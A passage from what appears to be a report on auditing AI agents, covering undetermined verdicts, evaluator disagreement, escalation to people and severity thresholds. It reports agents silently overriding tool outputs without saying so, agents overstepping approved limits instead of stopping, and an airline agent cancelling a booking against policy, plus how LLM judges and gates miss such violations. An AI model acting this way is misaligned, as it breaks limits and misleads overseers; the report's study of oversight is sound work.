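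Finally, the trace may not contain the fact that decides the verdict. For example, a hospital's agent might send a patient's test results to her brother. This is acceptable if she agreed to it on the phone and a breach of privacy if she didn't, but the trace is identical either way. Similarly, when a user types "my manager said I could", the trace records the claim but doesn't show whether the manager gave permission.

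### A verdict of "undetermined"

An audit that can only pass or fail actions must do so even when the evidence is insufficient. Suppose that out of 1,000 actions, the evidence shows that 900 were acceptable and 20 were violations, but is insufficient to judge the other 80. Counting the 80 as passes gives a violation rate of 2%, counting them as failures gives 10%, and leaving them out gives 2.2%. With a third verdict, "undetermined", the organisation can report that the rate is between 2% and 10% and look for the records that would narrow the range.

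An action should be marked undetermined when the record has no evidence about something the rule requires, even if the judge is 99% confident. For example, if a policy requires consent and nothing in the record bears on consent, the judge's confidence must be based on something else in the record or on its own assumptions. The abstentions in *Trust or Escalate* differ because they depend on the judge's confidence.

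Kadu and colleagues require each test task to pass a set of checks before any agent attempts it. Each check results in a pass, a violation or a monitor error. A monitor error means the software couldn't assess the requirement. It never counts as a pass, so the task is kept out of the evaluation. After an agent's run, the software also leaves open any part of the verdict that the archive can't support.

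Kadu and colleagues tested whether their software would notice bad evidence by giving it deliberately corrupted archives. In one test, a language model designed the cases after seeing only excerpts of the rules and the archive format. The software caught 24 of 26 corruptions and gave no verdict on the other two. In another test, a different model designed the cases and wrote the code that produced the corruptions. The software caught 25 of 39 and counted 12 as clean, and it rejected 3 of 16 intact archives. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected answers in that test, so the exact error rate is uncertain. Even so, a third verdict can't help when the software doesn't notice a gap in the evidence.

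Financial auditors have long had verdicts for insufficient evidence. International Standard on Auditing 705 applies when they can't obtain enough appropriate evidence about a company's accounts. If undetected misstatements could be material but not pervasive, meaning that they matter but don't affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts "except for" the possible effects of the matter. If the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the auditor disclaims an opinion. An adverse opinion, which rejects the accounts, requires sufficient evidence that they are wrong. An auditor who can't carry out a planned procedure, such as attending a stock count, must also consider whether another procedure would provide the evidence.

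An agent audit could borrow both forms. If an agent edits forty files and sends one email without clear consent, the audit can pass the edits and mark the email undetermined. If half the trace is missing, the audit may have to withhold a verdict on the whole session. An accountant can finish with a disclaimer, but the agent's proposed action still has to run or wait, so the organisation needs a default for undetermined actions. The default also affects the quality of future records. Company managers have good reason to produce missing documents, because a disclaimer alarms lenders and investors. Developers have less reason to improve their logs if undetermined actions go ahead.

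### Recording how a label came about

Even a definite label can rest on less evidence than it appears to. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) studied this by giving eight language models arithmetic word problems and a faulty calculator. Each model produced up to 1,000 traces. Every calculator call had a 15% chance of returning a plausible wrong number, such as one that was off by one or two. The researchers logged the true value beside the returned one so they could compare the automatic labels with what had happened.

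Deterministic checks labeled the traces. One recorded verification if the agent repeated a calculation. Another searched the next 30 steps for the wrong value and the true one to determine whether the error had spread.

In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The agent carried on with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the mistake, and reached the right answer. The labels recorded a correct answer, a recovery from the error and no verification. Each label followed its rule, but none recorded that the agent had replaced the tool's result without saying so. The researchers' automatic check found this behavior in 10% of the errors it could classify for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85% for Mistral Large 3. These shares are approximate, since human annotators confirmed only 75% to 87% of the flagged cases they could judge.

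Sometimes the check found neither the wrong value nor the true one later in the trace, so it returned "inconclusive". In a pilot study, this happened for 56 of 155 errors with Nemotron 3 Ultra and 12 of 17 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. The researchers then changed the check to recognise values inside longer expressions and in the agent's text. On the same traces, only 6 errors remained inconclusive for Nemotron and 2 for gpt-oss-20b. Most of the seemingly missing evidence had been in the traces, so it makes sense to improve how the software reads a record before paying people to read it.

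Unfinished runs had a large effect on the scores. Nemotron 3 Ultra was right in 83.1% of its 1,000 runs, but in 95.3% of the runs that produced an answer. Of the rest, 79 reached the step limit and 49 stopped without answering. In a second task, which involved looking up chemical data, a fault in the server's software ended 359 of gpt-oss-20b's runs. In runs without planted errors, the model scored 52% if those cut short by the fault counted as failures and 97% if they didn't. A developer who saw only the 52% might retrain the model instead of repairing the server.

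Adeniji and colleagues store each label with its supporting evidence and any known risks of mismeasurement. They also record whether the check's question applied to the case and whether something cut the run short. If a human corrects a label, they keep the original and store the correction beside it. A reviewer can then tell a check that found no violation from one that had nothing to examine.

People who read the traces did not always agree. Two annotators who couldn't see the automatic labels read 40 randomly chosen traces. They agreed on every final answer, but on whether the agent had verified its work in only 30 cases. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.29. The sample is small, but both annotators could see every step, so their disagreement probably came partly from the vague definition of "verified", which a third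 annotator with the same trace and definition would not have resolved.

### What incident reports leave out

Important facts are also missing from published accounts of serious incidents, even though the people who write them have more time than any automated audit has. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) examined 22 reports of agents acting outside their approved limits and 102 safety evaluations, dated from January 2025 to September 2026.

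In nine of the 22 incidents, Bouke could not establish whether the agent's task had been possible within its limits. This affects the repair, because if the task was impossible, the fault may lie with the people who set it as well as with the agent. In 13 incidents, the developers stated that the agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help. In five others, they did not say whether it stopped.

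Only one report made clear whether the agent had a working way to stop. In that report, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. It then tried to give up seven more times. Without those details, a reviewer would have seen only that the agent kept going, and might have tried to correct its persistence instead of fixing the command.

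The reports rarely covered blocked attempts either, so a reader usually can't tell how many times an agent tried before it overstepped. Most incidents during evaluations also lacked a detection date. One incident with complete dates took place on 18 June, and the developer detected it on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. An organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence before detecting the incident.

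A second reader answered some of the same questions without seeing the original answers. The two readers agreed on whether the task had been possible in 55% of cases, and in nearly all the others, one inferred a definite answer where the other chose "unknown". Bouke then adopted a stricter rule for whether the agent had stopped. The answer is "no" only if there is a statement that the agent continued, and "unknown" if nothing is said either way. An LLM judge could follow the same rule.

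The evaluations had similar gaps. In 79 of the 102, the published results didn't separate an agent that ran out of attempts from one that failed. Bouke chose the questions to suit a statistical model of how agents stop or overstep, so another auditor might rank the omissions differently. For incident reports, Bouke recommends a short list of required facts:

- whether the task was possible within its limits, and whether the agent could stop or ask for help and did so
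- what in the environment allowed the action to take effect
- how many agents took part and how they communicated
- when the event happened, when someone detected it and when the developer disclosed it

### Would the missing fact change the verdict?

Nearly every trace lacks something, so sending every incomplete trace to human reviewers would defeat the purpose of an automated audit. A missing fact matters if learning it could change the verdict. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application that requires both residency and employment. A mistake about residency can reverse the decision for an applicant who has a job, but an applicant without one is rejected wherever they live.

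They treat each condition in a rule as satisfied, not satisfied or unknown. Let C be the list of condition states and A the function that turns the list into a decision. To test condition t, they leave the other conditions unchanged and calculate

T(c) = A(C with condition t set to c)

for each of the three possible states c. If T(c) is the same for all three, condition t cannot affect the decision.

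Suppose a company lets its agent delete data only if the person asking owns the data and a current backup exists. The audit has no information about who owns the data.

| Is there a backup? | Verdict if the person owns the data | Verdict if the person doesn't | Does ownership matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| No | Fail | Fail | No |
| Unknown | Undetermined | Fail | Yes |

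If there is no backup, the audit can fail the deletion without contacting the owner. It should therefore check for a backup before trying to find the owner. Software can do the check in a second, while finding the owner may take an hour.

Ordinary code can run this test when the policy lists its conditions. The test is much harder when a language model has to work out from a written case which facts matter. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on contract and eligibility cases by changing one piece of evidence at a time and recording whether the decision changed. They then gave it 207 unaltered cases, 85 of which contained a marked piece of critical evidence. It judged 68.28% correctly, compared with 63.77% for the best alternative method and 58.9% for answering "not critical" every time.

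The full system did much better when it received the original case and the altered one together. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of case, was 90.8%, against 66.6% when it saw only the original. Thinking of a change that would matter therefore seems harder than working out the effects of a given one. Judging whether a missing fact matters may be harder still, because the cases in this experiment contained the relevant evidence. For now, a model's opinion that a gap doesn't matter is a weak reason to ignore it, and a policy that lists its conditions gives the audit something firmer to check.

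### When the rule is unclear

Sometimes the trace contains every relevant fact but the verdict is still unclear, because nobody has decided what counts as harm. For example, an agent may give a supplier a colleague's direct phone number to speed up a delivery. One company would consider that ordinary business and another a leak of personal data.

In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 2,293 agent records. Human experts labelled each record safe or unsafe and flagged the borderline ones. For the 1,476 records about accidental harm, the researchers made two more sets of labels, one judging the borderline records strictly and the other leniently. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 78.2% on the strict labels to 90.0% on the lenient ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 83.5% to 74.1%. Only the labels differed, so accuracy partly measured whether a model judged harm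 as strictly as the labels did.

AgentAuditor helps a judge apply the chosen standard. It takes roughly a tenth of the records with their human labels, has the model write reasons for each label, and shows the judge the examples most similar to each new case. With this help, GPT-4.1 reached 86.5% on the strict version and 93.8% on the lenient one, narrowing the gap between them from 11.8 points to 7.3. So when many cases depend on the same unclear rule, a person with the authority to set the standard may help more by labelling examples than by deciding each case individually.

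The experiment does not show whether a judge can recognise a borderline case itself. Luo and colleagues tested only safe and unsafe verdicts, and every record the experts had flagged as ambiguous still had a definite label in both versions.

### What a person can add

Human review fills a gap in the evidence only if the reviewer can get information that the automated audit lacked. In the earlier cost example, clearing an action with a 1% chance of being a violation costs $100 on average, less than blocking it, and a review costs $20. Suppose the 1% estimate is right and all the uncertainty comes from one missing fact. A reviewer with the same record can do no better than clear the action, so review raises the expected cost to $120. If the reviewer can establish the fact with a ten-minute phone call, the expected cost falls to $20. Establishing the fact saves at most $100, so an hour's search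 at $120 isn't worthwhile.

When evidence is missing from a trace, a human reviewer helps only if they can obtain the missing fact or are entitled to judge without it. People may read a trace better than software does, which can justify a review on other grounds, but reading it better won't reveal what a patient said on a phone call that the trace doesn't record.

When the evidence is incomplete, who may decide depends on whose interests are at stake. The owner of some old test data can say "delete it, I don't care who asked", and then it no longer matters who asked. She has no more evidence than the software had, but the loss is hers to accept. A hospital manager, however senior, can't consent for a patient in this way, and the user in Anthropic's "cancel my job" incident couldn't agree to cancel somebody else's job. A security team that knows neither the user nor the job's owner would be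 guessing, unless company policy lets it decide such cases.

### From missing fact to escalation

The audit should start by retrieving evidence that already exists, such as the full tool output, the access log or the backup's status. Code should fetch this evidence rather than a prompt reminding a model to look for it. In Kadu and colleagues' clinic task, Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 2 of 16 cases when it received a reminder and a link to the appointment record, and it followed the link only once. It booked correctly in 15 of 16 when the page displayed the new location. Those agents were booking appointments, not auditing, but OpenAI's reviewing agent also rarely runs the read-only checks available to it for filling gaps in the evidence.

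If the fact isn't in any record, the audit should ask the person who has the context. The question should name the missing fact, because "Did the patient agree that her brother could receive these results?" is much easier to answer properly than "Approve this message?" When permission is in doubt, the audit should ask whoever can give it, because neither the agent nor the user who benefits can confirm it for them. The audit should save the answer with the time and the name of the person who gave it, so that the next audit doesn't find the same gap.

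The organisation holds the action until the answer arrives. A proposed message stays unsent, and the agent works on something else. If the action has already run, holding means pausing the steps that depend on it and keeping the logs and backups that could show what happened. This step has to come earlier if harm is spreading or the logs are about to expire. Waiting can also cause problems, since an appointment may go to someone else, so every hold needs a time limit and a default for when it runs out. For example, Claude Code has a two-minute limit on critical deletions, with refusal as the default.

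The software should escalate a case only after its search has failed and the person with the context can't be reached or can't answer. The case should go to someone who has another way to find the missing fact or the authority to decide without it, along with a note of what is missing and where the software has already looked. If no such person is available, the verdict stays undetermined and the default applies.

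## What should happen when evaluators disagree?

A customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent cancels it anyway and ends the conversation politely. An LLM judge that reads the transcript passes the agent's work, while a program that compares the airline's database with the correct outcome fails it. A person could decide which verdict is right by reading the transcript and the policy. But the case reaches a person only if the organisation runs both evaluators and escalates their disagreements.

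*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared four automatic evaluators on the same conversations and checked their verdicts against human labels.

### Four evaluators on the same conversations

Im used 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, acted as the agents and produced 2,160 episodes, each of them one conversation with one simulated customer. Every episode received four verdicts:

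- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls, but has neither the answer key nor the policy.
- A policy-aware judge is the same model with the full policy in its prompt.
- A deterministic check compares two facts: whether the task called for a write, meaning a change to the database, and whether a write happened. If the two differ, the episode fails.

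The judge read each episode twice and gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of episodes, but it matched the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%. When the two disagreed, the judge was nearly always more lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed and failing only 17 that the benchmark passed. An organisation that ran this judge twice and escalated only when the verdicts differed would have sent about 2% of episodes to a person and missed almost all of the disagreements with the benchmark.

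To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing the answer key or any evaluator's verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. On request handling, the benchmark's scoring matched the human labels in 81.8% of episodes, the check in 76.6%, the policy-aware judge in 62.2% and the plain judge in 58.4%. The plain judge passed work that the humans failed in 39.9% of episodes, and failed work that they passed in 1.8%. On policy compliance, none of the four did better than answering "compliant" every time, which would have been right in 68.8% of episodes.

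In 11 of the 120 episodes the agent had made a forbidden write, like the cancelled reservation. Both judges passed all 11, while the benchmark's scoring and the check failed them. The judges had received shortened versions of long conversations, so Im reran both judges on the full text. The plain judge then caught one forbidden write and the policy-aware judge still caught none.

The check's perfect score should be read with some caution. Im counted a forbidden write when the people judged the decision wrong and the agent had changed the database in a task that called for no change. By construction, the check marks every such episode as a failure. The experiment does show that both judges missed violations that comparing two facts reveals.

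### Stronger judges and the policy document

Im then gave the 120 labelled episodes in full to two stronger models. The two annotators had found 55 of these episodes correct in every respect, so the table shows both how many good episodes each evaluator failed and how many forbidden writes it passed.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
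| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Deterministic check | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, was clearly the best judge without the policy. It agreed with the people on how the request was handled in 73.7% of episodes. This is not significantly different from the check's 76.6%, but the sample is too small to show that the two are equally good. With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 correct episodes, and its agreement with the people fell to 58.0%. The policy had almost no effect on the weaker judges. An organisation therefore can't assume that a better model or a fuller prompt will remove the need for a second kind of evidence. All these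 judges came from one company, and other models may behave differently.

### Disagreement as a reason to escalate

The plain judge and the check disagreed on 21.8% of the 2,160 episodes. If an organisation had sent those episodes to human reviewers, they would have read about a fifth of the caseload and received all 11 confirmed forbidden writes. Im did not test a rule that combines the two evaluators, so this is a calculation from their separate verdicts. In about nine out of ten disagreements, the judge had passed an episode that both the check and the benchmark failed, which suggests that few of the reviews would have been wasted.

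At $20 per review, this rule costs about $4.40 per episode. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of the airline episodes and 0.8% of the retail ones. If disagreements are equally common in both domains and reviewers stop every forbidden write, the rule saves money in the airline tasks when a forbidden write costs more than about $23 on average. In the retail tasks, the break-even cost is above $500. The airline tasks include many requests the agent should refuse, so an ordinary caseload may be more like the retail tasks.

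The rule would still miss many other mistakes. The people judged the agent's decision about the database wrong in 53 of the 120 episodes. The judge failed 8 of those and the check failed 24, so at least 21 passed both. Most of the errors that the check missed were writes the task called for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time, as when an agent books the right customer on the wrong flight. To catch these, an evaluator has to compare the content of the write with the request. A stricter judge also helps. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy failed 51 of the 53, so at most two would have passed both it and the check. But it also disagreed with the check on at least 38 of the 55 fully correct episodes, and people would have had to read all of those.

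The check also requires information about whether a write was expected. In the experiment, this came from the benchmark's answer key. Im suggests that a company could specify it for each type of request, but that is too coarse for the airline, where the fare and timing determine whether a cancellation is allowed. If the company had listed all cancellation requests as calling for a write, the check would have passed the forbidden cancellation. The company would have to turn the policy's conditions into code, and it couldn't use this check where the policy is too vague for that.

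A deterministic check can be wrong even though it always gives the same answer. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers inspected the hardest tasks from more than 30 agent benchmarks and rejected roughly a third of the candidates as broken. In one programming task, the tests failed correct solutions because they looked for labels and log messages that the instructions never mentioned. A reviewer who receives a disagreement therefore needs the evidence behind both verdicts, including what the check required.

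To reduce human review, Im proposes that developers rerun a fixed set of tasks whenever they change the agent, and that people read only the episodes that the check now labels differently.

### Why the gates failed

Im also tried to prevent forbidden writes. A verifier, again GPT-4.1 mini, compared each proposed write with the policy and a summary of the conversation. In the mildest version, the system logged a rejection but let the write proceed. In the next, the agent saw the objection and could revise its draft up to twice, but the last draft went through even if it still failed. The strictest version blocked a draft that still failed and ended the episode, which in a real service would mean a handover to a person.

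None of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With GPT-4.1 mini on the airline tasks, 11 episodes had forbidden writes only when run without the gates, and 4 had them only when run with the strictest gates, a difference that favors the gates. With GPT-4.1 on the retail tasks, the gates seem to have done harm, as 17 episodes succeeded by the check's standard only without the gates and 4 only with them.

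Im traced two of the retail failures to the verifier's summary, which kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, the customer asked for a legitimate change to a pending order. The word showing that the order was pending came at about character 950 of a tool result, so the summary omitted it. The verifier rejected the change five times, and the system then blocked it and ended the conversation. The judge passed the episode. The five rejections were one error repeated, because they all relied on the same truncated summary. The judge's two matching verdicts were likewise one error repeated. A database lookup would have settled whether the order was pending, without human review.

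### When evaluators agree for the wrong reasons

An organisation might try to expose more errors by adding judges from other companies. This helps less than one would expect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap on cases where judges had to choose the better of two answers. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

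n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The researchers ran five small open-weight models with two prompts each, which made ten judges. Their average correlation was 0.206, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

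These averages affect how many mistakes reach human reviewers when disagreement triggers escalation. If two judges are each right 92% of the time and err independently, the second contradicts 92% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, it contradicts only about 40%, and the other 60% look like confirmed verdicts. The small open-weight models' errors correlate only weakly with those of the strong models, at about 0.07, so a small model that is right 66% of the time would contradict about 55% of a strong judge's mistakes. But the two would disagree on about 35% of all cases, compared with 6.5% for two strong judges, giving reviewers over five times as many cases to read. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share before relying on their votes.

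Even unanimous judges can be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of them. An organisation that sent only split votes to people would have reviewed 681 items and still missed those 29 errors. A third of the items were deliberately chosen because they divided people most, which inflates the numbers of both split votes and unanimous errors. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, and weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

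Letting the evaluators discuss a case can make the result worse. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied 14,400 cases in which several AI agents played medical specialists, discussed a case and combined their views. In 98.42% of cases, agents at some point repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. In 28.76%, the system deferred to a specialist's role without checking the case when it combined the views, and in 5.11% a mistaken consensus overrode a minority that had been right. In one of those, an agent noticed enlarged ventricles on a scan, but two others read the ventricles as normal and the summary adopted their reading. In another case, three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the coordinating agent treated the conflict as a difference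 in terminology.

A language model also did this auditing, and medical experts rejected 48 of a sample of 200 failures it had flagged, so the percentages are approximate. The examples are still a reason for each evaluator to record its verdict before seeing the others'. Zhu and colleagues also want clinicians to see how the agents voted, why any dissented and which contradictions remain, since a polished summary can hide all three.

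Evaluators with different information can also agree on a wrong verdict if none of them has the whole case. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which the harm appears only when facts from separate screens are combined. For example, one page lists a spa session in a 40 °C tub, and another shows that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. When two annotators saw single pages from the harmful tasks, they flagged 2 of 144. When they saw the whole task, they refused the harmful request in all 144 judgments. If one evaluator reads the booking page and another reads the client's file, both will pass the booking and nothing will reach a person. The checks in Im's study exposed errors because they used information that the judge lacked, but at least one evaluator also has to combine the facts.

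### Why human reviewers disagree

Human reviewers who receive an escalated disagreement may not agree either. In Im's study, the two annotators gave the same answer on the handling of the request in 84.2% of episodes, on the decision about the database in 75.0%, and on policy compliance in only 65.0%. They then met to clarify what compliance meant and decided to judge it by the situation at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke the policy and then corrected its mistake would count as compliant. After independently relabelling all 120 episodes, they agreed on compliance in 74.2%.

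Cohen's kappa nevertheless fell from 0.317 to 0.306. Under the new definition, both annotators answered "compliant" more often, so the agreement expected by chance, which kappa discounts, rose from about 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this effect, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. The meeting probably helped more than kappa suggests, but the two annotators still gave different answers in one episode out of four. A company that sends a policy dispute to a single reviewer may therefore get a verdict that another reviewer would reverse. Across all three questions, 62 of the 120 episodes contained at least one disagreement that the annotators had to settle afterwards.

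The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who label data. They distinguish several causes that look the same in the results, including careless error, instructions that don't settle the case, and differences in people's values. Managers often treat every disagreement as an error and refuse to pay the annotators, which doesn't help if the instructions were unclear.

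Suppose an agent looks for the source of a leaked password by opening employees' messages, and two reviewers disagree about whether it should have. One of them may have overlooked that a folder was marked private. That is a careless error, and pointing to the folder resolves it. Or the rule may be unclear. If the policy allows searches of "company accounts", the reviewers may differ on whether that includes private chats on a company laptop. Or they may agree on the facts and on what the policy means, for instance that it allows any search "in proportion to the threat", and still disagree because one gives more weight to security and the other to privacy.

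An organisation can test for careless error by giving a reviewer the same case again some weeks later. If the answer changes, inattention is a likely cause, since a reviewer who disagrees with others because of their values should give the same answer both times. Harvey and colleagues report that researchers have suggested this test, but that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research measured whether people's answers stayed consistent.

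An organisation can test whether a rule is unclear by revising the wording and seeing whether disagreement shrinks. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 pilot cases to find gaps in its guidelines, filled them, and then had five people label each case. The five people chose five different labels in only about 1% of cases. The researchers took this as evidence that the remaining disagreements did not come from unclear guidelines. That inference is weak, because a rule with two plausible readings would split the annotators into two groups and rarely produce five different answers. Asking the reviewers to write down how they read the rule would be a more direct test.

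It is sometimes hard to tell an unclear rule from a conflict of values. When Im and his colleague decided that a corrected violation counts as compliance, they also decided that the outcome matters more than the process. An airline might well accept that for a changed flight booking, but a hospital would be unlikely to accept it for an agent that opened the wrong patient's file and then closed it. Two annotators can adopt a working definition for a study, but in a company, someone responsible for the policy should decide.

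### Majority vote, expert or jury

A majority vote works well against careless errors. If three reviewers each make mistakes independently in 10% of cases, their majority is wrong in 2.8%. The organisation can get the same result more cheaply by asking two reviewers and calling a third only when they disagree, which would happen in 18% of cases. At $20 per review, this costs an average of $43.60 per case instead of $60. But if the rule is unclear, the vote only shows which reading is more common among the reviewers, and if their values conflict, the largest group always wins.

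Expert adjudication suits disputes that depend on knowledge. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes a study in which two annotators answered questions about patients with a blood cancer. When they disagreed, a senior haematologist reviewed the same records and either decided the question or abstained. For each dispute between two answers, the study also recorded whether the cause was a slip that would not change a clinical decision, a real difference over treatment, or a question or record that allowed more than one defensible answer. Recording the cause helps evaluators choose a remedy, because a slip calls for more care and an ambiguous question has to be rewritten. However, nobody is left to correct the expert's mistakes, and knowing more about blood cancer doesn't entitle a doctor to decide how much privacy a patient should give up.

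*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for cases in which groups of people have lasting disagreements. The paper applies it to toxic online comments, where more than a third of annotators, on average, disagree with a label of "toxic". A classifier trained on majority labels learns the view of the largest group, and nobody has to say whose view that is. In jury learning, a model learns from each annotator's past labels to predict how that person would rate a new comment. Whoever runs the system then explicitly chooses the jury's makeup, for example six women and six men, and the software repeatedly draws matching annotators, predicts their votes and combines them into a verdict.

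When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original data set implied. Their choices changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model.

In an audit of AI agents, Gordon and colleagues' method would be more useful for finding contested cases than for deciding them. It can calculate the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict. If replacing one security engineer with one ordinary employee turns a pass into a fail, the case depends on whose values count, and a person should decide it even if the predicted vote is lopsided. An organisation would need many past labels from each reviewer to do this. The method also shifts the power to decide to whoever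 assigns the jury seats. And since the votes are predictions, the people whose views the model simulates have not taken part in the decision and may have changed their minds.

### Who may settle a conflict of values

When evaluators disagree because one of them made a careless error, any competent second reviewer can resolve it. When they disagree because a rule is unclear, the case should go to the person responsible for that rule, such as the airline's head of refunds, because a reviewer who chooses an interpretation is making policy without the authority to do so.

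A conflict of values should be decided by someone who has authority over both interests and will answer for the result. In the case of the employees' messages, the head of security is a poor choice because that office represents one side. A senior manager responsible for both security and staff would be better, and should hear from employees or their representatives before deciding. But even that manager can't consent on behalf of a patient whose records the search would expose.

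Until someone with authority rules, the verdict should stay open and the organisation's default for undetermined actions should apply. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement, notes that for questions of interpretation it may be better to record the disagreement than to force a single answer. The organisation can record that it held the action by default and that its reviewers were split.

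### From one ruling to later audits

If a ruling settles only one case, the same dispute will come up again in the next one. While settling their disagreements, Im's annotators had to decide whether an agent must still carry out a request when the customer confirms it and then leaves the conversation before the agent acts. They decided that it must, added this rule to their written guidelines, and applied it to all seven episodes in which this had happened. They also kept the original labels and wrote down a reason for each change.

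A company can do the same with its audit. The person who decides should say whether the ruling is a one-off exception or a new rule. A new rule goes into the policy with a date and a version number. If its conditions are precise enough, a programmer adds them to the deterministic check. If not, the case and the reasons for the ruling can serve as an example for the LLM judge, as in AgentAuditor. The company can then rerun the audit on stored traces and have people review only those whose verdict changes. Some of these may need repair.

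The company should also relabel cases that reviewers labelled under the previous rule, or leave them out. A judge that learned from the old labels would apply the wrong standard, and any confidence threshold based on them would be distorted. The company should keep the original labels on file beside the new ones, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also recommends. It can then give new cases of the same kind to two reviewers and check whether they disagree less often than reviewers did before the ruling. If they don't, the new wording hasn't settled the question, which should go back to the person who made the ruling.

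## How serious must the possible harm be before a person has to decide?

Some actions need a person's decision even when the audit reports high confidence and the trace is complete. If an airline's evaluators all wrongly approve a flight change, the airline can usually rebook the customer. But if an agent is about to delete the only copy of a clinic's records, agreement among the evaluators is much less reassuring, because nobody can undo a mistake. An organisation has to specify in advance which actions need a person's decision, using criteria more precise than "serious" so that software can apply them.

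### What makes harm serious

The most obvious factor is the size of the possible harm, whether lost money, injury or lost data. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that makes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. The estimate of harm should cover the worst plausible result, since the most likely result of most actions is harmless. For example, a command to empty a temporary folder is usually harmless, but it may wipe a disk if the path is wrong.

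Reversibility matters as much as the size of the harm. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes money transfers, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. Undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. An administrator can revoke someone's access in seconds, but that person may already have read the files. A company can restore a deleted table only if someone notices the loss before the last good backup expires.

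The effect of a loss depends on how many people share it. A $10,000 loss might ruin one person or cost 10,000 people a dollar each. An agent can also repeat the same mistake many times. If it overcharges customers by $4 on each of 50,000 invoices, the total is $200,000, but an audit that examines actions only one at a time will never reach its severity threshold, because no single invoice looks serious.

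Some people can't protect themselves from harm by an agent because they don't know what it did. A developer who sees a bad edit can reverse it, but a rejected job applicant may never learn what an agent did with the application, and a patient can't object to a disclosure she doesn't know about. IMDA advises organisations to give users a human contact in case an agent malfunctions or they are dissatisfied with its decision, but this helps only people who know that an agent was involved. X0PA, a recruitment-software company in IMDA's guidance, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection.

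When a person can help depends on how long the harm takes to complete. If a payroll file waits at the bank overnight, a reviewer has hours to stop it, but a reviewer has to check an instant transfer before it is sent.

### The case for mandatory review

Under the expected-cost rule, if a violation could cost $10 million, a $20 review by a perfect reviewer is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above two in a million. To show with 90% confidence that violations are rarer than that among the actions an audit clears, reviewers would have to label about 1.15 million cleared actions and find no violations. Few organisations will ever have that many labelled examples of, say, deletions from a live database. Made-up test cases can show whether the audit recognises a disaster but not how often one will occur. Mandatory human review avoids the need to estimate this probability, which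 nobody can do reliably.

Some losses also can't be compensated. Under the expected-cost rule, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million counts as a cost of $10,000. That makes sense for a company that can absorb the occasional loss, but a small clinic might close after the first one. The rule also adds up costs that fall on different people. If a company saves $20 on each of a million reviews and one patient's diagnosis reaches her employer, the patient bears the loss but gets none of the savings.

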